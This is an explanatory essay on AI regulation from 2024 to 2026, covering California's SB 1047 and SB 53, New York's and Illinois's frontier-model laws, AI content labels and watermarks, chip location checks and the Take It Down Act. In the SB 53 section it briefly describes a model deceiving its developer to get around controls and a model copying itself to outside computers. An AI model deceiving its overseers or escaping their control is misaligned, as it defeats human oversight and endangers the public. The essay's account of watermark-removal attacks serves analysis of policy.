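Casper and his co-authors have the better argument about the danger, because the most convincing evidence of a catastrophe would be the catastrophe itself. But the tobacco comparison is imperfect. By 1965 there was strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, which the companies were disputing, whereas in 2024 the evidence that AI might escape human control came mostly from experiments and theory. Casper and his co-authors show why thin evidence shouldn't stop a government from acting, but they don't show that any particular restraint would work or that SB 1047 was the right way to act.

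California's working group also used the tobacco example, but to argue for disclosure. Cigarette makers knew the dangers of smoking and hid them, and AI companies know more about their models than anyone else does. This use of the example fits better because it depends only on who has the information.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The working group published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener used it to shape a new bill, SB 53. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 37 votes to none. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented the law as a way to protect the public and help innovation. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the signed text, which differs from the vetoed bill on almost every point.

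| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | A protocol detailed enough for an outsider to check | A published framework describing the company's own approach, which it must follow |
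| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | None |
| Release | Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | Permitted, with a published summary of the risk assessment |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut the model down promptly | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None, but companies must describe how they use outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
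| Whistleblowers | Employees, and also contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Employees responsible for safety risks |
| Cloud companies | Must check customers who buy enough computing to train a covered model | No duties |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, if there is harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |
| Changes to the threshold | A state agency, by regulation | The legislature, on a department's advice |

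SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in some respects. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have fined a developer only if its violation had hurt someone, damaged or stolen property, or created an imminent threat. Under SB 53, a large company can be fined simply for breaking its own framework. The framework must also cover unreleased models the company uses internally, and the company must regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from that use. SB 53's compute threshold includes later phases of training, such as fine-tuning.

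But under SB 53, each company writes the framework it has to follow. The Assembly's privacy committee noted that the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. A company may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, when SB 53 was in force, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which the law did not require it to keep.

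Anthropic supported SB 53 and told legislators that the bill would formalise what it and many other developers already did. The bill probably passed so easily mainly because these practices already existed. It fits Kingdon's criteria very well, since it cost little, specialists liked it and companies had shown that they could comply. For the same reason, the law changed little at first. It is mostly useful for stopping companies from abandoning these practices when competition gets harder, which was Anthropic's argument for it.

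The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still objected that a company could face a $1 million fine for a paperwork error. They also repeated Newsom's point about small developers, citing DeepSeek, and the working group had likewise cautioned in its report against thresholds based on a company's size. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is far below the compute threshold, so the law does not cover it, regardless of the company's revenue.

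Legislators also departed from the report in their treatment of audits. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, in line with the working group's emphasis on outside evaluation. In the last weeks, legislators removed this requirement, along with protection for whistleblowing contractors and a maximum fine of $10 million. The lack of evidence that such measures work can't fully explain why California dropped them, because the governor's own experts had looked at the evidence and favoured independent evaluation.

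SB 53 also defines a reportable incident more narrowly than SB 1047 did. If someone steals a model, or its developer loses control of it, SB 53 generally requires a report only if a person is killed or injured. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Otherwise, a company whose model copied itself to outside computers and hurt nobody might not have to report it. SB 1047 would have required a report if the escape demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

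California's law is intended to produce evidence, so it is strange that the state will mostly learn about AI accidents after they have hurt someone. American aviation authorities have collected confidential reports of near misses since the 1970s, because near misses reveal the same faults as crashes and happen much more often.

### New York and Illinois

New York made a similar change within a single bill. The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as RAISE, passed the legislature in June 2025. That version prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended act closely follows SB 53, drops the ban on risky releases, and cuts the fines to $1 million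 and $3 million. It keeps New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

These states are unusual. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, studied the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one. The committees wrote more about the benefits of AI than its risks, and their discussion of risks tended to be cursory.

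Illinois then brought back SB 1047's requirement for independent audits, which the California and New York laws had left out. The state's House passed SB 315 unanimously in May 2026 (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes it as very similar to the other two laws apart from its annual independent audit. New York had initially passed a similar requirement, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) found no equivalent in either state's current law.

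The Illinois act's audit requirement applies to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The disclosure and whistleblower duties start on 1 January 2027, and the duties to have a safety framework and an audit start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

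Lawyers disagree about the combined effect of the three laws. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois law as another piece of a growing patchwork, whereas Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the states have in effect created a national standard. For frontier models, the second view is closer to the truth. The laws overlap heavily, and a company that releases a model nationwide can't easily leave out three states that lawmakers estimate make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). If that holds, one state's audit requirement may be enough to get every large American developer audited.

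### What an audit can certify

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois act as a move from self-reported safety to independent verification. That is true of companies' conduct, since the audits will confirm that companies comply with their own standards, as NYU Stern explains.

Suppose a company's framework commits it to test every new model for help with biological weapons, and to add filters if the model scores above a set level. An auditor can check the dated test results and whether the filters were working on the day of release, and ask whether a manager overruled the safety staff. Auditors do similar work in many industries, and it requires access and some technical knowledge but no scientific breakthrough.

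The auditor can't certify that the company chose the right level, because nobody has established what the right level is. The auditor also can't certify that the model is safe, because an outside test has the same weaknesses as the company's own. A clean report in 2028 would show that a company had kept its promises, but readers could easily mistake it for a finding that the model was harmless. Newsom's worry about a false sense of security may apply better to these audits than to the bill he vetoed.

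Audits could also make frameworks worse by discouraging specific commitments. An auditor can more easily find that a company broke a promise to run a particular test by a particular date than a promise to "consider appropriate measures." SB 1047 addressed this by requiring protocols objective and specific enough for an outsider to check. SB 53 has no such rule. If Illinois regulators don't insist on specific commitments, careful companies could get worse audit reports than companies that make vague promises.

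Some auditors exist already. Research organisations such as METR and Apollo Research test models for dangerous or deceptive behaviour, usually with the developer's permission, and accountants and certification firms have long audited security controls. Certifiers can also check how an organisation manages AI against an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. It covers matters such as who is responsible and how the organisation assesses risk, but sets no level of danger at which a company should hold a model back. Frontier safety audits still lack a settled standard. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute partly to develop one.

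California has concentrated on auditors. Its two 2026 laws on the subject are AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, and SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney. As first proposed, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Under SB 813's more ambitious original version, the attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI models, and developers who volunteered for certification would have gained a defence against some injury lawsuits.

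McNerney's original design would have encouraged companies to seek certification without requiring it. If a certificate protects a company in court, a weak standard can leave injured people without compensation as well as mislead the public. Approved organisations would also be competing for customers who want to pass. AB 1405's enrolment system addresses misconduct by auditors, but not the lack of knowledge about what a safe model looks like.

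Auditors' independence will be hard to secure in Illinois too. Very few companies have both a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million, so a few auditors could handle all of them. But an auditor with only one or two possible clients would depend financially on keeping them.

Still, waiting for a finished standard might have meant waiting indefinitely. Congress required listed companies to publish audited accounts in 1933 and 1934, but the American accounting profession issued its first formal auditing standards only in 1939, after a large fraud. A federal body to inspect auditors followed in 2002, after Enron collapsed. Mandatory audits created demand for standards, and scandals exposed the gaps. Illinois is trying something similar. Technology-forcing laws require technology that does not yet exist, and Illinois is requiring audits before there is an established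 institution to carry them out. SB 1047 would have moved faster, with audits starting in 2026 and state regulations on auditing due a year later. By delaying audits until 2028, Illinois has given auditors about eighteen months to prepare.

### A step toward a remedy or a substitute for one

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that supporters regarded the law as a critical first step. Some evidence supports this view. Illinois required audits less than a year after California passed a bill without them, and auditors need a written framework to check, so disclosure had to come before audits or alongside them. California's emergency office must publish a summary of reported incidents every year from January 2027, and another department must advise annually on whether the definitions need updating. Legislators could use the summaries and the advice to write a stricter law.

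The disclosure law that followed Bhopal is an encouraging precedent. Reported releases of the original group of chemicals fell by nearly half in about a decade, although researchers dispute how much of the fall the reports caused. Every factory reported in pounds, so newspapers and neighbours could compare them. AI companies, however, describe their risks using tests and thresholds they choose themselves. The privacy committee warned that documents about AI models vary so much in detail that they can make some models falsely appear safer than others. Until the reports are comparable, the public can't tell which company is worst, so public pressure on that company is unlikely to work.

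Disclosure is arguably a substitute for safety guarantees. Two legislatures voted to prohibit the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, but neither prohibition became law, and no state has revived the duty of care or the shutdown requirement. Newsom, Hochul and the companies could point to a safety law, which may have made it harder to argue for another. An auditor has no grounds to object if a company decides that a dangerous model is worth releasing and its framework allows that.

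Disclosure has been a step toward one part of SB 1047, independent audits, and so far a substitute for another, the duty of care. Audits were unproven and short of standards in 2024 and are now on the way. Courts have worked out what reasonable care requires in new industries for more than a century, usually one case at a time, though companies could fairly say that nobody knew exactly what it required of an AI developer. People injured by an AI system can still sue for negligence under ordinary law, but California gave up the attorney general's power to enforce a duty of care before anyone was hurt. Legislators wrote in their findings for SB 53 that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but they did not include due care among the bill's duties.

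## 2023 to 2026: labels for AI-made media and location checks for chips

Since 2023 legislators have also taken up two remedies that depend on technology nobody had shown to work at scale. One is a label, readable by people or software, that marks a picture, recording or text as made by AI. The other is a remote check that a chip sold to, say, a Malaysian data centre hasn't ended up in China, to which the United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips.

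Technology-forcing laws have worked before, and the best-known success is the US Clean Air Act of 1970.

### What made the Clean Air Act work

Congress ordered carmakers to cut the hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide in new cars' exhaust by 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90% a year later. No company could do this in a mass-produced car. Legislators had based the targets on how clean the air needed to be and left the engineering to the industry.

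The deadlines slipped repeatedly. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused the carmakers a one-year extension in 1972, but granted one in 1973 after a court made it reconsider. After more delays, carmakers had to meet the hydrocarbon limit in 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit in 1981. Congress relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides, and the original figure returned only in the 1990s.

The law still changed cars quickly. Along with the 1973 extension, the EPA set interim limits strict enough in California to require catalytic converters, which turn much of the pollution in exhaust into less harmful gases. About 85% of American cars from the 1975 model year had one.

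Being able to measure the result helped most. A technician could run a car on rollers, collect the exhaust and calculate how many grams of each pollutant it produced per mile. Carmakers therefore couldn't dispute whether a car had passed, and inventors with a better device could prove that it was better.

Several other conditions also helped:

- A few large companies made nearly all the cars, and they couldn't sell a model that the EPA hadn't certified.
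- Chemists already knew how a catalyst worked. The main obstacle was lead in petrol, which ruins catalysts, so the EPA made filling stations sell unleaded fuel from 1974.
- Suppliers such as Corning and Engelhard stood to make money by proving the carmakers wrong.
- Officials could postpone a deadline without giving up the target.

Cheating was still possible despite measurement. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars had software that cut emissions only during the official test, which it could recognise. Researchers had caught the company by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road.

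### Two ways to label a picture or a text

Signed metadata is a record, attached to a file, of what made the file and how it was edited. Adobe, Microsoft and others support a common format called Content Credentials. The software that creates a picture calculates a short code from the picture's contents, adds the code to the record and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the picture has changed since.

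A watermark is a pattern in the content itself, which in text can be a statistical bias in word choice. A language model usually has several reasonable choices for its next word. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a design in 2023 in which software uses the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into favoured words and the rest, then nudges the model towards the favoured ones. The division changes with every word, so readers don't notice the bias, but someone who knows the rule can detect it by counting the favoured words.

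If half the vocabulary is favoured each time, an ordinary text of 200 words would contain about 100 favoured words, and fewer than one in 100 million such texts would contain 140 or more by chance. In a text of 20 words, the same proportion, 14 or more, would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Detection can therefore be very reliable for an essay but not for a short post. It is also harder when the model has little choice of words, as in a famous quotation.

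Pictures have much more room than text for a hidden label. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes how Google's SynthID uses one neural network to add an invisible pattern to a finished picture and another to look for it.

### How the labels fail

Metadata is easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and many websites discard it when they compress an upload. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and they had to open the description to see this.

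A genuine signature can also be misleading. In September 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a photographer found a way to make the camera sign an image it hadn't taken.

A watermark survives a screenshot, and Google's researchers report that SynthID, the watermark Google uses across its products, also holds up well against a wide range of alterations. Watermarks are less resistant to deliberate removal. In 2025, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo tested a removal tool on several published watermarks, and even the most resistant was then detectable in only 43% of images. *MarkNull* (2026) reports that SynthID also failed badly against several removal attacks in a test on 20 images. The sample was very small, and the testers had to use Google's Gemini chatbot to detect the watermark because Google hasn't released its detector code.

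Better engineering may not solve this. In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Hanlin Zhang, Boaz Barak and colleagues argue that no watermark can withstand every attacker who can tell a good picture from a bad one and make small changes without spoiling it. A detector must flag almost no unmarked pictures, or it would accuse innocent people. So only a small share of the equally good versions of a picture can count as marked, and an attacker who keeps making small changes will eventually reach a version that doesn't. The proof depends on assumptions about what attackers can do, and it doesn't show that removal must take little effort. Still, chemists in 1970 had no comparable reason to think clean exhaust was impossible.

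A person with a downloadable model has a simpler option, which is to switch off the code that adds the watermark.

### From pledges to laws

In July 2023 seven American companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the White House they would develop "robust" ways for people to know when AI had made a picture or recording. The pledge had no deadline and no measure of robustness. The *Wall Street Journal* reported a year later that OpenAI had a text watermark that was 99.9% effective on long enough passages but hadn't released it. In an OpenAI survey, nearly a third of ChatGPT users had said they would use it less if it watermarked its text and a rival didn't.

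Labels did well on most of Kingdon's criteria for whether a policy idea survives. They cost little, hardly anyone objected to them in principle, and companies had already promised them. Three large jurisdictions now require them.

| | European Union | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act, Article 50 | Labelling measures of March 2025 | SB 942 |
| In force | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
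| Content | Text, images, audio and video | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | Images, audio and video |
| Hidden mark | A machine-readable mark | Metadata, with watermarks encouraged | A hidden disclosure of the provider, system and date |
| Visible label | On deepfakes and some texts | On content that might confuse the public | If the user wants one |
| Required strength | Robust "as far as this is technically feasible" | A national standard for the label's format | Very hard to remove, where technically feasible |

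The package that postponed the high-risk duties also set the European date for systems already on sale, a delay of only four months. California had planned to start in January 2026 but moved its date to match Europe's. From 2027, large online platforms in California must also show users any origin data they find in a file, which matters because a label is of little use if the platform discards it.

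Compliance was poor before these duties began. Bram Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used AI image generators for *Missing the Mark* (2025) and found adequate watermarking in 38% and adequate labelling of deepfakes in 18%. The news site Indicator put 516 AI-made posts on major social networks for an audit published in October 2025 and found that the platforms correctly labelled about 30%.

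China has the longest record of enforcement. Its internet regulator announced in February 2026 that it had punished more than 13,000 accounts and removed over half a million items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. These figures don't measure how much unlabelled content officials missed.

Nobody knows that second number, so the comparison with cars fails here. An official can ask a generator for a thousand pictures, check them for marks, then compress and crop them and check again, which is much like testing a car on rollers. But the official can't measure what share of all AI-made pictures online have a label, because the detector can't distinguish an AI-made picture without a mark from a photograph.

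The strength of a watermark can be measured, for example by the share of marks that survive compression, but the European and Californian laws set no such figure and require only what is technically feasible. In 1970, Congress required a 90% cut in car emissions whether or not it was feasible. Under the newer laws, a company whose watermark is easy to remove can argue that nobody has made a better one, and it may well be right.

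Someone faking a politician's voice also wants the label gone, whereas drivers had no particular wish for dirty exhaust, although some ruined their catalysts with cheaper leaded petrol. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire got phone calls in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Most of these laws would not have helped voters who answered, because a phone doesn't show metadata or check for watermarks.

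### Whether a weak label is worse than none

Critics of labelling worry that people who get used to labels will start to trust whatever doesn't have one, so a labelling law would make unlabelled fakes more convincing. Newsom raised a similar worry about false security when he vetoed SB 1047.

A 2020 study by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues provides some evidence for this. When the researchers put warnings on some false news headlines, people believed those headlines less, but they found the false headlines without warnings slightly more credible than people who saw no warnings did. The researchers called this increase in credibility the implied truth effect. However, their warnings were about whether a story was true, and AI can also be used to illustrate true stories. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2024 that people rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, even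 when the headlines were true or written by humans.

Supporters of labels reply that most people who post AI-made pictures aren't trying very hard to deceive anyone and won't bother to remove a mark, so labels help with most of the material. They add that careful forgers could fool people before the laws too. The implied truth effect may also be avoidable, since it disappeared in a second experiment when Pennycook and his colleagues marked some true headlines as verified. Cameras that sign their photographs similarly mark real pictures.

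The reply is persuasive for everyday content but much weaker for the dangers politicians usually mention when they propose labels, such as election fraud and fake evidence, because the people behind those have good reasons to remove the mark. Whether labels do harm in such cases probably depends on how detection tools word their results. "No mark found" is accurate, but a tool that displays "not made by AI" whenever it finds no mark will sometimes help a forger. California requires large providers to offer a free detector, but each provider only has to detect its own products. Someone with a suspicious picture may therefore have to try several detectors, and negative results from all of them would still prove very little.

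### How a reply shows where a chip isn't

The label laws try to reach anyone who uses an image generator, while location checks cover expensive chips that have serial numbers and are designed by only a few companies. Even so, the American government has had trouble finding these chips. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes advanced AI chips as straightforward to smuggle and lists verifying their location as an unsolved problem.

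Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how chip smuggling usually works. A shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. A shipment can range from a handful of chips to 10,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has too few staff to follow every shipment.

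The proposed check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place sends a chip a random message. The chip signs the message with a secret key built into it and sends the reply back, and the server records how long this took. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time sets an upper limit on the distance:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for a distance of at most 150 kilometres. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Mainland China is over 2,000 kilometres from Singapore at its nearest point, so the chip isn't there, but it could be in Singapore, Malaysia or much of Indonesia. In practice the chip is probably well inside the limit, because light travels about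 a third more slowly in optical fibre and cables rarely run straight.

If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the limit becomes 6,000 kilometres, which includes all of China. But the chip may still be in Malaysia on a slow network. The check can therefore clear an owner whose chip replies quickly, but a slow reply doesn't prove that the chip has been moved.

The servers also have to be close to the chips, especially near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a server there could rule out that a chip was in China only if the chip's reply arrived in under a millisecond. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) recommend dense networks of servers near the countries where smuggling is most likely.

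The recorded locations of the servers must also be correct. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) combines the distance limits from many measuring points into one region where the computer must be. One of its 169 points recorded a reply faster than light would allow, because the operator had registered the wrong location for that point. The other measurements exposed the mistake, but a scheme with only one or two servers might have missed it.

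### What the check can't reveal

A chip can respond to a location check only when it is switched on and connected, so it can't respond from a crate or a warehouse. According to Transformer, the smuggling typically happens in transit. Officials would have to treat a missing response as a warning, so they would need a register of every exported chip and a deadline for each one to report. Some chips would miss the deadline because they were spares or broken.

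Avellar and Grunewald also describe ways to cheat. Smugglers can slow replies down to hide where a chip is, or take over one of the trusted servers. They can also use a fast private line to make a chip seem closer than it is, if the system converts delay into distance at typical internet speeds. Using the speed of light instead prevents this, but leaves a larger area where the chip could be. Anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could have another machine in Malaysia answer for it.

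A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that a company can rent computing power abroad without importing any components. A Chinese firm could train a model on chips in Malaysia that pass every location check. The Commerce Department addressed this separately in November 2026 with a rule on remote access.

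The alternatives also have weaknesses. American prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro hid smuggling from inspectors by setting out dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking that the machines run and telling owners to send randomly chosen chips to an American embassy within a day or two, which is hard to do if the chips are in another country. They would use the timed replies to flag suspicious cases and reserve inspections for those.

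Estimates of when chip location checks could be ready range from six months to four years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method as highly feasible but imprecise and puts it two to four years away. Avellar and Grunewald think it would take about one year, and Transformer cites an estimate of six months from the institute where Grunewald works. Engineers have already demonstrated a basic version on Nvidia's H100 chips. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, which would be trivial for Nvidia. But the demonstration involved a cooperative owner, and even if the check is nearly deployable, it remains unproven until it is tested against a smuggler with thousands of chips to hide.

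### The Chip Security Act

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in the US Senate in May 2025, and members of both parties proposed it in the House. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had recently claimed that there was no evidence of any diversion. Nvidia never endorsed the bill, and it insisted that its chips had no "kill switches" or back doors, though the bill required neither. That July, trade groups asked for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. Transformer reports a separate argument against the bill, that foreign customers might stop trusting American chips and buy from Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. That concern is fair, and it would apply even if the location checks worked perfectly. The doubts about feasibility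 weakened in December 2025, when Nvidia announced software that could estimate where its chips were, partly from network delays.

Legislators had already begun to soften the bill. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) doubled the deadline to a year. It also changed the requirement for chips from being "outfitted with" the check to being "secured by" it, which makes it easier to use something outside the chip. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to none in March 2026, soon after the Super Micro indictment. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version did not force companies to add location tracking, accepted some existing security practices, and let the Commerce Department waive parts of the rules.

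The bill then stalled until a scandal revived it. In November 2026 Huang briefly lost his job over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that American authorities are investigating for suspected smuggling. US officials suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence. Huang says he did not believe she was a spy, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. By then the Senate's version of the annual defence bill already contained the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Trump administration had discussed the bills with legislators but had not endorsed them.

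On 30 November, just before Congress questioned Huang, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to install its software, now called Fleet Intelligence. The software had been mostly voluntary until then, and Jacobs had doubted in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it would do much against smuggling, because operators could decline to use it. The new rule only partly addresses that objection. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 processors, while Nvidia sells millions a year. The company has not announced a start date or explained how it will verify locations during audits, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for customers who refuse.

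At the Senate Banking Committee's public hearing on 3 December, Huang acknowledged that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, but denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any. He placed the problem "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). He also said Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after someone blocked some inspections. A remote check would help in such a case, because an owner could block it only by keeping the chips from responding.

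That same day the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, became the last congressional leader to accept all three bills as part of the final defence package. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the package has passed every year for half a century but still has to pass this time. The Chip Security Act is close to adoption but not yet law.

The hearings made it much harder for Nvidia to oppose the bill, though they provided no new evidence that location checks work. By then the bill was already written and Nvidia had its own software to offer. A year earlier, Nvidia had led a successful effort to keep a different export bill out of the defence package.

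### Chip checks and the lesson of car exhaust

Location checks meet more of the conditions that helped the Clean Air Act than labels do. A few companies design nearly all the chips, and a manufacturer knows how many it has made. If officials kept a register, they could work out what share of exported chips had responded from a permitted country in the past month and what share had stopped responding. No one can produce such a figure for AI-made pictures. Smugglers also can't make a chip seem closer to the checking server than it is, because they can delay its signal but can't make it travel faster than light.

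The conditions that depend on Congress look weaker. Even the original bill required only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day it became law, so it demanded nothing the industry couldn't already do. According to Eastland, the version in the defence package would accept either location tracking or "inventory monitoring". If the Commerce Department reads that loosely, a company could comply by keeping better records, and the Super Micro case suggests that tidy records may be unreliable. The department could instead ask for the share of chips that respond in time and tighten the requirement each year, much as the EPA did with interim limits. This would also give diplomats a trial of the method, which some researchers hope to use to police an international limit on AI development.

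The value of location checks also depends on what the government does with the results. The EPA wanted cleaner air throughout the years of delay, but American policy on chips has been less steady. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that the checks make sense only while Washington cares about restricting China's access. The Trump administration has allowed case-by-case sales to China of the H200, a chip one generation behind those it still blocks. If a Chinese company may legally buy a chip, locating that chip in Shenzhen doesn't show whether anyone broke the law.

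## 2025 to 2026: risks with a remedy at hand move ahead

Three days after revoking Biden's AI order in January 2025, Donald Trump told officials to look for other policies that might hold back American dominance in AI. Heads of government had been concerned about loss of control in 2023, but leaders now largely stopped mentioning it in speeches.

American governments did much more about some other AI-related risks in the same political climate. Between May 2025 and November 2026, they adopted binding measures on fake nude images, the local costs of data centres, and orders of synthetic DNA, which AI might help someone turn into a biological weapon. For each risk, officials had a tool that predated the AI boom.

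### The change in Paris and Washington

The French government called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit and gave much of the programme to jobs, investment and AI in the public interest. JD Vance, the US vice-president, told delegates that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that contained little about catastrophic risks.

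Britain said it refused to sign because the declaration didn't deal adequately with national security or give enough practical clarity on global governance. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) see Britain as following the United States in this refusal and in the creation and renaming of its AI institute. The dates don't support the second example, since Britain announced and renamed its institute before the United States did.

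After the Paris summit, loss of control was mostly a subject for technical staff. AISI kept studying it, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended funding research into how AI systems work internally and how to control them. But most of the plan was about building faster, exporting more and removing rules. In Kingdon's terms, loss of control kept a minor place on the governmental agenda, with no decision in sight.

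The remedies were no worse in February 2025 than at Bletchley fifteen months earlier, and safety tests were probably better. The main change was that the United States had a new government with different aims for AI, so a shortage of ready remedies can't explain why the subject faded when it did.

### Attempts to override the states

Congressional Republicans next tried to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred enforcement for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who helped to defeat it, wanted to keep state laws that protected children online and musicians from AI copies of their voices. The ban would also have threatened SB 53, California's law on catastrophic risk, which Newsom signed three months later. Senators' concern for musicians may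 therefore have helped that law.

A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed that December. Trump then signed an executive order setting up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In it, he also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration disliked. He asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, but told them to exempt those on child safety and most of those on data-centre infrastructure. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Illinois passed its audit requirement the following year.

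### A duty to remove intimate images

In October 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used AI to make fake nude pictures of her and shared them on Snapchat. Her family spent most of a year trying to get them taken down. In June 2024 Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act. The House passed it 409 to 2, and Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026) explains that the act immediately made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, and gave online platforms a year to set up a removal process. The crime covers real pictures and AI fakes that a reasonable viewer couldn't tell from real ones. Mondaq's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is Now In Full Effect* gives the maximum sentence as two years in prison if the images show an adult and three if they show a minor.

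To get an image removed, the person in it sends the platform a signed request that identifies the image, gives contact details and states in good faith that they didn't consent. The platform then has 48 hours to take it down and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. A platform that doesn't comply can be fined up to $53,088 per violation, according to National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026).

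Many of the tools for this were already in use. American law has let copyright holders send platforms removal requests since 1998. Platforms can find copies by hashing, in which software calculates a short code from a file and uses it to recognise the same file later. National Law Review's *What Platforms Need to Know About Compliance* (2026) describes two existing services, one for adults and one for minors, that let platforms share these codes.

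The need to work out whether AI made a picture weakens labelling laws. The removal duty also avoids this problem, because the victim can recognise herself and the same rule applies to photographs.

Digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that people would use the Take It Down Act's removal process against lawful material. Under copyright law, people can contest the removal of their posts, and anyone who knowingly makes a false claim can be liable for damages. The Act has neither safeguard. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of such images, supported making their publication a crime but shared the concern about removals. Meta, Google and Snap, which would have to comply with the bill, backed it.

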